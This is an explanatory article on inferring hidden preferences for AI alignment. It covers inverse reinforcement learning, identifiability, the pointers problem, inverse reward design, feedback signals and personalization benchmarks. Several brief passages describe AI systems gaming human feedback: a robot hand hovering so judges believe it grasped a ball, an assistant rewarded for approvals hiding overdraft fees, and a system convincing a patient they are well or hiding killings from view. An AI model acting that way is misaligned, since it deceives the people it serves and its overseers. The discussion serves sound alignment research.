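# Inferring the hidden variables that decide what counts as a good outcome

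## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

Whether an outcome is good often depends on facts that nobody can observe directly, above all on what the person affected by it wants. Suppose a user asks a software assistant on the 20th of the month to pay the rent, which is due on the 1st. The user may want it paid immediately, or may want to keep the money in the account until the last moment, as a cushion or because their salary arrives on the 28th and paying earlier would leave them overdrawn. Paying at once could therefore be right or an expensive mistake. The user hasn't said which they prefer, so the assistant has to infer it from whatever evidence exists, such as how they paid in earlier months, what they have written, and what they chose when offered options.

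Control engineers, psychologists, econometricians and machine-learning researchers have all worked on this kind of inference, with little contact between the fields for long periods. They use different terms for the same few concepts.

### Evidence about something unseen

The user's wish is a *hidden variable*, also called a latent variable, which is a quantity that affects the data or the value of an outcome but that nobody observes. To learn about it, the assistant needs an *observation model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence for each value of the hidden variable. For example, the assistant might assume that a user who likes to clear bills quickly pays early in 80 months out of 100, and that a user who prefers to wait pays early in 30. These numbers are invented, but the assistant has to assume some numbers like them. Skalse points out in *The Theoretical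 Reward Learning Research Agenda* that what a person values does not appear in any type of data, so every method of learning it must assume how it relates to the data that do exist.

Now suppose that last month the user paid late, just before the due date. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observation model gives to the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.2 for a user who likes bills gone and 0.7 for one who prefers to wait. Multiply each likelihood by the *prior*, meaning the probability the hypothesis had before the evidence came in, rescale so that the results add up to one, and the outcome is the *posterior*:

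P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(x | θ′) P(θ′)

where θ is the hidden variable, x is the evidence and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Starting from even odds, one late payment lifts the probability that the user prefers to wait to 78 percent. Three late payments in a row lift it to about 98 percent, if the months are independent of one another.

Given enough months, the share of early payments settles near 80 percent or near 30 percent, and the assistant can tell which user it has. A hidden variable like this is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the observation model. But a user who "prefers to wait" may like a cushion in the account, or may be happy to pay early and only be waiting for the salary. As long as the salary comes on the 28th, both kinds of user pay at the same times with the same probabilities. The two hypotheses are then *observationally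 equivalent*, meaning that they predict exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A long payment history rules out the user who likes bills gone but leaves both of these possibilities open. The wish is therefore *partially identified*, meaning that unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one.

The remaining uncertainty has no effect until a month when the employer pays early. In that month, one of these users wants the rent paid on the 20th and the other does not. Asking the user a single question might have resolved the uncertainty years earlier, because identifiability depends on the kind of evidence as well as on the hidden variable.

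### Decisions that unfold over time

A payment made today changes what the account can cover tomorrow, so the assistant faces a sequence of linked decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the framework that econometrics and machine learning now share for such sequences in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An *environment* consists of the states (the date, the balance, whether the rent has gone out), the available actions (pay, wait) and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A *reward function* assigns a number r(s, a) to each action a in each state s, and the framework treats the person as trying to accumulate as much reward as possible. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 today.

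A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward a person can expect from following it, starting in state s:

V(s, π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with high value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function behind observed behaviour.

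An error in the inferred reward function matters only through the actions it leads to. *Regret* is the value lost by acting on an estimate instead of on the truth:

Regret(s) = max V(s, π) − V(s, π̂)

Here π̂ is the policy that looks best under the estimated rewards, the maximum runs over all policies, and the true reward function scores both terms. An estimate that doubles every true reward causes no regret, since the same policy is best either way. An assistant that mistakes a user waiting for the salary for one who likes a cushion also causes no regret, as long as the salary arrives on time.

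*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows what unlimited observation would reveal about a person whose policy depends only on the current state. If every state keeps recurring, an observer can count how often the person takes each action there, and the proportions converge on the policy. Similar counts give the probabilities of moving from state to state. But the policy and these probabilities do not, in general, determine the reward function. A constant reward function makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour, and less trivial families of reward functions also fit a given policy equally well.

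Rewards become necessary when someone wants to know how a person would act, or would want others to act, in a situation that has not yet come up. If circumstances never changed, a copy of the person's policy would do. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest tax rates on new cars in the world. The rate has varied so little that the record alone could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners prefer and used those preferences to simulate other tax rates, so the accuracy of their forecasts depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

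### From choices to strength of preference

People do not always pick the option they like better, so an observation model for choices has to allow for slips. The most common one is the *softmax choice model*, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

P(A) = exp(β u(A)) / [ exp(β u(A)) + exp(β u(B)) + … ]

The utility u(A) is how much the person values option A. The constant β, called the *rationality parameter*, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the best one.

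With only two options, the formula depends on a single quantity, β times the gap in utility. Suppose someone picks A over B 73 times in 100. The odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so β times the gap is about 1. The gap could be 1 with a β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the person is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

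More data reduce sampling error but don't help separate β from the gap. The 95 percent margin of error on the product of the two is about 0.44 after 100 choices and about 0.04 after 10,000. Being unable to separate them may be harmless for a single person, because doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change which option is best for them. It matters when an analyst wants to weigh one person's gain against another's loss and the two may differ in how carefully they choose.

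Softmax errors are also random and rarer when more is at stake. Real mistakes are often biased in one direction, which the formula can't represent.

### Where the problem comes from

Control engineers met the inverse problem while trying to say what good control is. They could compute the best control law, the rule that turns measurements into steering commands, once they had a performance index to minimise, but choosing that index was the hard part. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes designers who tried one index after another in a computer program until the resulting system looked right to them, which left the real criterion in the designer's judgement. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the question by seeking all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He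 solved this problem for a narrow class of systems, with linear equations, constant coefficients, quadratic costs, a single control variable and a fully measurable state.

The word "all" in Kalman's question shows that he was asking for a set of answers from the beginning, and control theorists went on to study when two objectives are interchangeable. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for two criteria to produce the same optimal control law under fixed dynamics. Obermayer and Muckler had meanwhile applied Kalman's method to people, using published mathematical models of human operators in tracking tasks to compute what those operators might be optimising. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators do optimise something. They also saw that the exercise is uninformative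 without restrictions, since a suitably chosen loss function makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one.

The choice model developed separately, in psychology. Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each item a person compares produces an inner response that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person prefers whichever item produces the larger response. The share of wins then indicates how far apart two items are, but only in units of that variation. This is an early form of the ambiguity in the 73-in-100 example. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler rule in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is exp(β u), this is the softmax model for two options. Duncan Luce extended the idea to larger sets of options in 1959.

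The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula from different assumptions in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists treated choice itself as random, whereas McFadden assumed that people always choose what is best for them and that the analyst sees only part of what they care about. Utility is then the sum of a visible part and an unseen part that varies from person to person. If the unseen part follows a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is the softmax formula. On this reading, β is inversely proportional to the spread of the unseen part. A low β may therefore reflect either a careless chooser or a poorly informed analyst, and the analyst cannot tell which from the choices alone.

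McFadden tested the method on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later admitted in Access Magazine that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the team had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. A model can therefore predict well and still be wrong about what people want.

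John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of decisions in 1987. In his version, a person values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and the softmax formula applies to that total. Stuart Russell posed the problem in machine learning in 1998 and, as Cao and colleagues note, already saw that it was ill-posed. Andrew Ng and Russell followed with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. They characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then used a rule of thumb to pick the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. A computer can find this answer efficiently, but the choice depends on the rule because the evidence doesn't determine which reward function is correct. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir avoided having to pick one by computing a posterior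 over reward functions, which preserves the uncertainty about the reward.

Rawat and Rust show that econometrics and machine learning have since converged on much the same mathematics. Economists mostly use it to predict the effects of a new policy, while machine-learning researchers use it to find a reward function for training a machine. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

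### The order of the work

The steps have a natural order, because later work rarely repairs an early mistake. In the rent case, somebody first has to decide whether to follow the wish behind today's message or the one the user would stand by after looking at the account. The analyst then chooses the evidence, such as payment records, written instructions or a direct question, and an observation model for each kind. Before computing an estimate, the analyst can check identifiability by asking what a thousand months of records would determine. If they would determine too little, more months will not help, and the analyst needs a changed environment, other people's behaviour or a further assumption. It is worth computing an estimate and choosing the next question to ask only after this check. The assistant then has to test its estimate and decide whether to pay, wait or ask, with some doubt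 remaining. The task is harder when nobody has named the hidden factors in advance, when the evidence comes from people who want different things, or when the judges who supply it cannot see the outcome they are judging.

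## Deciding which hidden variable is meant

An analyst trying to learn what the user in the rent example wants could be looking for any of four hidden variables. The first is the user's reward function. The second is the user's *type*, a label such as "pays early" or "prefers to wait" that sorts people into a few groups. The third is a fact about the world, such as whether the salary has arrived. The fourth is something that exists only in how the user thinks about their finances, such as "money I can safely spend", which has no field in the bank's records.

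An estimate of one of these variables can be useless when another is needed. The type takes little data to learn and predicts ordinary months well, but it leaves out the reason for waiting, which matters when the salary comes early. The full reward function would determine what to do that month, provided the assistant also knows that the salary has arrived. If the assistant takes "money I can safely spend" to mean the current balance, while the user mentally subtracts next week's insurance bill, it will misread the user's choices when money is tight.

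Researchers often skip this choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and argues that the field has hardly examined what human values are.

### Mistaking a belief for a preference

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she does know will conclude that she prefers fast food.

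Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, because it treats people as planning with the true transition probabilities T. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function R together with T̃, the simplified version of the environment that the person has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

where ζ is the path the person took. They tried both methods on three small mazes in which some wall squares were passable. A simulated walker who didn't notice these gaps and preferred a pink goal could reach it in only one maze, and went to a yellow goal in the other two. The ordinary method concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly chose pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 percent got this case right, against 98 or 99 percent in three easier cases. The instructions had told them that walkers might overlook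 the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can use this possibility, but not that they would think of it unprompted. The joint method had similar help, since the researchers had specified in advance what a walker might overlook.

The same paper gives a limit on how much value an observer can lose by ignoring T̃:

loss ≤ γ · R_max · D / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest single reward, and D measures the largest mismatch between the true transition probabilities and those the person plans with. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the person thinks a door opens 95 times in 100 when it always opens. D is then 0.1, and the loss can be as high as 9 times the largest reward, when the most anyone could collect in total is 10 times that reward. So in the worst case, a small error about someone's beliefs could ruin an estimate of their preferences.

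### The real state and someone's estimate of it

Beliefs also come between an outcome and the rating a person gives it. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts on video. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the two quantities involved:

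true value of what happened = Σ (strength of each feature) × (how much the person likes it)

rating given = Σ (strength the person believes each feature has) × (how much the person likes it)

If grasping the ball is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the hovering hand has a true value of 0 but gets a rating of 1, because the judges believed it had grasped the ball. An analyst who takes the rating as a response to what the hand actually did will infer that people like hovering, when the correct inference, based on what the judges believed, is that they like grasping.

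John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives a more disturbing example. An AI system tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. The person gives low rankings to other worlds whose pictures include news coverage of mass graves. These rankings fit the hypothesis that the person objects to mass killings only when they appear in the news, and a system that acted on this hypothesis would try to keep killings out of sight.

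The person objects to the killings themselves, even those they never hear about. A better ranking procedure only partly helps. The system could ask the person to rank descriptions of its possible actions, but as Wentworth points out, the person would then have to foresee all the consequences of each action. Some actions might even involve concepts the person lacks, as genetic engineering would have for a premodern thinker.

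### The pointers problem

Saying that a system should serve the real state rather than the estimate assumes that we know which real state the person's values refer to. Wentworth shows why this is hard by using an idealised person who reasons perfectly. This person has a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and chooses the action A that maximises expected utility:

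E[ u(X) | do(A) ]

Here X stands for the variables in the model, and do(A) means that the person performs the action. Few of these variables are observations. The person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light their eyes detect and the vibration their ears detect. Since the inputs to u are mostly inferred in this way, the person's values are a function of latent variables in their own model.

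A second agent, such as an AI system, may try to help the person using a model with different variables. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in the second agent's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to define what "correspond" means. Three things can go wrong.

The variable a person cares about may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts when there are no ghosts. This is often harmless, since a person who stops believing in ghosts can still care about their family as before. It is more serious if the person was honest because they felt a duty to please ancestral ghosts, and they wouldn't trust their own first reaction to learning that there are none. What they want in a world without ghosts may then not yet be settled. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) describes a less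 extreme version, in which the things people care about exist but are quite different from what they imagine.

The person may also never compute the variable. Suppose someone's utility is the sum of their family's welfare and a distant stranger's welfare, and nothing they do affects the stranger. The stranger's term is then the same for every action, so they can compare actions without computing it. They would behave identically if they cared nothing for the stranger, so their behaviour cannot reveal whether they do. An AI system whose actions do affect the stranger needs the missing term. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2023) proposes inferring such values from a person's other values, arguing that human values have a rational structure. That may well work for many values, but it relies on an assumption about the structure that choices like these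 cannot test.

Finally, the person's data may not be enough to determine the variable's value. No amount of reasoning will recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, and someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy but never find out.

If the helper adopts the person's model, it inherits the errors in that model, but if it uses its own, that model may contain none of the variables that the utility function takes as input.

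### The diamond maximiser

The same difficulty arises for a goal that seems to need no interpretation. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, asks how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. The definition looks exact, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem is to locate diamond in the agent's *ontology*, the set of things its model treats as existing, when we may not know what the world ultimately consists of or how the agent represents it.

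Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and they have it measure diamond with a utility function that counts carbon atoms with the right four bonds. The agent runs experiments in our universe and gets results that depend on nuclei and quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly, and the simplest one that fits is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe containing this computer, and nobody can say what it would do to the carbon in ours. It may still predict what the camera will show extremely well, and its utility function is exactly the one the programmers wrote.

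A sensible agent would redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no general formula for it. It also involves a judgement of value. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. Someone who set the goal before anyone knew of neutrons never decided whether carbon-14 should count as carbon. People face a similar question when they ask how far their concern for persons extends to chimpanzees. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that concepts regularly split, merge and change their boundaries as explanations improve. According to *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), in general no translation between two models of the world preserves every feature, so a designer has to choose which ones to keep.

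A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that the example is misleading. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's ontology, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real human values. A system that had learned from experience what a "programmer" is could presumably repeat the same learning process after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to the story of the imaginary computer, but it is weaker for carbon-14, because relearning a concept from old examples won't settle a case that the examples never covered.

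### Translating a concept and acting on it

Alignment researchers who took up Wentworth's problem have separated several difficulties that the ranking example combines. People can't evaluate whole worlds, their behaviour is consistent with more than one set of values, their concepts may be missing from the system's model, and for a system that serves their values, changing those values might be easier than satisfying them.

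The third difficulty suggests translating between the two models, but a good translation may not exist. Many psychologists think of depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single cause underneath. A system might model every symptom and every link between them in detail without having any variable for depression. It could still help someone who wants to be rid of depression, if they have good reason to think the system tracks their condition better than they do. Patients already trust specialists on this basis. The standard has to be accuracy about the condition as the patient understands it. If the standard were agreement with the patient's estimate, the system could meet it by convincing the patient that they were well.

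Some readers of the post objected that it conflates finding a concept with making a system pursue it. An alien could understand human happiness perfectly and still not care about it. The reply was that even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the system, developers must be able to say which variable it is, or design feedback that rewards only the intended thing. An assistant trained to maximise how often a user taps "approve" might represent the user's wishes accurately and still learn to hide overdraft fees. The objectors are right that finding a concept and making a system pursue it are separate tasks, and a correct estimate completes only the first. Getting a system to report what it has worked out, which researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*, is a further task.

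### Do language models already have the concepts?

A language model learns to predict vast amounts of human writing, and it could hardly do this well without representing much of what people mean by "fair", "safe" or "overdrawn". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) asks whether alignment researchers should now consider human values easier to specify than they had thought, given how well GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints. Part of the dispute that followed was about whether "human values" means what people say they value when asked or what they would endorse after long and careful reflection. A language model can report the first about as well as a passer-by can, but its fluent answers are much weaker evidence that it can identify the second.

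Lang and Forré give conditions under which developers could rely on a model's concepts. There must be a linear map that expresses each feature the person cares about as a weighted sum of the model's internal features. Developers wouldn't need to write the map down, because they could fit the reward directly to the internal features. The same map must also turn the model's reading of a video into what a human judge would believe on seeing it, including any mistakes. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human judge, or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but their paper is theoretical and tests neither idea.

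Some evidence supports the linear map. Lang and Forré cite several studies that found human concepts as directions in models' internal states. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) builds on such findings. It looks for the direction of a named value, such as "security" in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, and shifts the model's state along it. This method assumes that values lie along directions. Making the output sound more concerned with security doesn't show that the direction matches what a particular person means by the word.

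Good answers to test questions are also weaker evidence than they look. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise the model could pass the exam while using a different concept.

The best reply to the optimistic case, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026), grants that current models have usable versions of "helpful" and "harmless". But the training text contains no examples of an AI system far more capable than people, so a model that reached that level would have to extend its concepts to situations nobody has written about. A model trained intensively on mathematics and programming would do this through a different process from the one humans would use to extend their values.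 Bostock doubts that there is a simple, natural concept of "good" on which both would converge. The model's concept could therefore match the human one on everything written so far and still differ from it in new situations.

Commenters answered that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either, and that motives instilled early in training may persist. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues instead that safety depends mostly on a system's motives to reject dangerous actions, which need not rest on especially human concepts. That would leave much less to get right, but an assistant would still have to work out when to pay the rent. A language model's concepts are a reasonable first guess for everyday matters like rent, where the user can correct them, but it's unclear whether they also work in unfamiliar situations. Research on *natural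 latents*, variables that different models of the same world should share, may eventually help, but *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says it still lacks precise worked examples.

### Writing the target down

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems in specifying a target: deciding what it should be, finding out what people in fact want and what actions will lead to, and coping with changes in the target over time. An analyst can address much of this on paper before gathering any data. For the rent assistant, the list might look like this:

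1. Name the variable and its possible values. Here it is how much the user values each payment date, given the balance and whether the salary has arrived.
2. Say whose variable it is, and at what moment. For the rent, this means choosing between the user's hurried wish and their considered one.
3. Choose between the real state and a belief about it. "The landlord has the rent" and "the user thinks the landlord has the rent" call for different evidence.
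4. Define the person's concepts in terms that the system can check, and list the cases that the definition leaves open. Does "money I can safely spend" include a refund that hasn't arrived yet?
5. List what the person may not know or may have wrong, such as how long a transfer takes.
6. State which decisions the estimate will serve and in what circumstances, including unusual ones such as a change of payday.
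7. Decide what would prompt a fresh look at the target, such as a new job or a complaint about a payment that followed the estimate exactly.

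## Choosing the sources of information

Once the target is written down, the assistant needs evidence about it. The payment records are easy to consult, but as long as the salary comes on the 28th, the assistant can't tell from them whether a user likes to keep a cushion or is waiting to be paid. A cancelled payment, a standing instruction, a complaint in an old chat or the lowest balance each month might be more informative. Each of these needs its own observation model, because people produce them in different ways and for different reasons.

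### A common form for every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one recipe for building these models. Treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed the options. Then map each option to the behaviour it leads to, a step they call *grounding*. Reward functions score behaviour and can't score a sentence or a button press directly, so this step has to come before the softmax model can supply the likelihood:

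P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the chosen option, ψ(c) is the behaviour it maps to, r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of that behaviour, and the sum runs over all the options.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to the kitchen, and its owner presses the off switch. The owner could either do nothing, which maps to the robot's whole planned route, or press, which maps to the route so far followed by standing still. Let standing still be worth 0 and reaching the kitchen be worth 2, and let β be 1. If the owner doesn't mind the rug, continuing is worth 2, and the probability of a press is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the owner does mind, crossing the rug subtracts 4, so continuing is worth −2 and the probability of a press is about 0.88. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, one press raises the probability that the owner minds the rug from 50 to about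 88 percent.

The press shows only that the robot's remaining plan was probably worse than standing still, though, not that the rug was the problem. An owner who doesn't mind the rug but doesn't want the robot in the kitchen could also value the rest of the route at −2, and would press with the same probability. Stops are also rare, and some come only after a near miss.

The calculation also depends on knowing which options the person had. If the robot crosses the rug and nobody presses the switch, this counts as evidence under the formula that the rug is fine, which is a mistake if the owner was out and couldn't press it. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for every signal whose options the robot has to guess.

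The same two steps cover most of the other signals:

| Signal | Options the person had | Behaviour that the choice maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The way the person did it |
| Comparison | The two results on offer | The result the person picked |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Stopping | Press the switch or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or the full plan |
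| Approval or disapproval | Approve or disapprove | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Everything the person might have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
| State of the surroundings | Every state the place could be in | Any past actions that end in that state |

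The row for approval is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how its performance compared with their expectations. Someone who expected excellent work may therefore give a thumbs-down to work that is quite good.

### Showing, comparing and correcting

A single demonstration can rule out many reward functions because the person chose it over the other ways of doing the task. But it leaves out whatever the person couldn't do or didn't know about, such as a shortcut to the bakery through an unlocked building. Demonstrations also take time and require someone who can do the task.

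To answer a comparison, a person only has to recognise the better of two results. Each answer is quick to give but provides at most one bit of information, and none about what the two results share. If a robot's two possible routes both end in the kitchen, the choice between them can't show whether the person wants the robot to go there.

Corrections also leave out some information. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, Jeon and colleagues spread the push smoothly over the whole movement and treat the resulting path as better than those other pushes would have produced. Because the endpoints stay fixed, the push gives information about the route but not the destination. The person also has to be there to push the arm, and if it is heavy, they may not move it as intended.

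In simulations on small maps, Jeon and colleagues let a learner ask for either demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards fastest at first but soon added little, while comparisons took longer but gave a more precise result. Other researchers had already used demonstrations first and comparisons second, for Atari games in 2018 and for robot motion in 2019. The simulated reward had only three weights and the simulated person never made a mistake, so the finding that demonstrations should come first is more credible than any estimate of how many comparisons would replace one demonstration.

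### A written goal and the settings its author had in mind

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that the true reward still has to be inferred after a designer writes down a reward function. The written reward, they argued, is only one more piece of evidence about the true one, and it's informative only about the settings the designer was thinking of.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

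The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value, in the training setting, of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

The training maps contain no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava fits the written reward exactly as well as one that ignores it. The written reward therefore gives the robot information about dirt and grass but none about lava.

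Averaging over this uncertainty wouldn't keep the robot safe. Suppose the short route crosses lava and is worth 10 plus the unknown value of the lava, which is −20, 0 or 20 with equal probability. The long route is worth 8. The short route is worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. The short route's worst case is −10, so the robot takes the long route.

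The tests used grid maps with about 5 percent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, whose averages depended on the terrain. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The cautious robot did worse because it was harder to infer the possible true rewards from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

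A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the programmers set the value of one action to zero under every reward function, the robot picks that action unless the alternative is better under all of them. The model assumes that designers make random errors, but a designer who forgets about lava will probably forget it in every draft.

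Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important next step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method and describes other forms of caution, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

The same reasoning applies to a standing order. If the user wrote "pay the rent on the 20th" when their salary arrived on the 15th, the instruction is good evidence of what they want while payday stays the same, but weak evidence once it moves to the 28th.

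### Instructions and past conversations

A sentence takes little effort to produce and can express a goal that would take many demonstrations to show, but it leaves a lot out. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water." Jeon and colleagues avoid this reading by considering what else the speaker might have said. Someone who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have told it to, so the instruction suggests that the robot should go somewhere by a dry route. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation.

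Behaviour can reveal some of what an instruction omits. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) describes a system that looks for cases where a person acts differently in two scenes under the same instruction, then uses a language model to infer preferences that would explain the difference. Having people narrate every demonstration instead would be too much work for them.

Written guidance for AI systems also deals with unstated goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and asks for care about people's "deep interests and intentions". It also asks Claude to treat people as adults "capable of determining what is good for them". Care for a user's interests gives an assistant a reason to check whether paying the rent today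 would overdraw the account. Respect for the user's judgment gives it a reason not to overrule someone who knows about the overdraft and wants to pay anyway. These passages describe what an assistant should try to infer, but it still needs an observation model to work out what a particular user intends.

Past conversations are a large source of such evidence, which users have already produced for other reasons. *Where and What* (2026) applies the same Bayesian rule to them as to any other evidence. The likelihood is the probability that a language model gives to a user's action, assuming the user wants a particular item. This avoids writing an observation model by hand, but it assumes that the language model's predictions of how people talk hold for this user.

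*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models recover preferences that users never stated. It uses 100 synthetic users, each with ten preferences and three more that follow from them, for 1,300 in total. The ten appeared in the conversations in four ways, from a plain statement to hints about good and bad experiences scattered over several sessions. Unrelated talk lengthened the histories to as much as 247,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

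Seven models, including GPT-5, did worse as the hints became less explicit and the histories longer. They also did worse on the three further preferences. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences often helped as much as more elaborate methods, though retrieving relevant passages worked better for the longest histories. Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. If a user dislikes a certain feature, the three wrong answers share it, so the model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user.

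Another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, focuses on preferences that users never state. GPT-5-Chat, a model from 2025, answered 45.6 percent of the questions correctly with histories of 32,000 tokens and 41.4 percent with 128,000. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, reached 62.9 and 51.9 percent with a much smaller model. They trained it to link past conversations to a new request through its internal representations, without relying on shared words. In one case, a user had said that a salad fitted their "dietary needs" and the other dishes didn't. When the user later asked for an indulgent dessert, three other memory systems recommended dairy. The comparison with GPT-5-Chat somewhat favours the smaller model, because it was trained for this kind of task.

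The newest test uses real people, though its evidence is a log of daily life rather than chats. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 to 44 days of records from 42 participants, who also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. They then asked 54 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict the answers. The best score from the full log was 55.0 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. Adding a profile of the participant and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2 percent.

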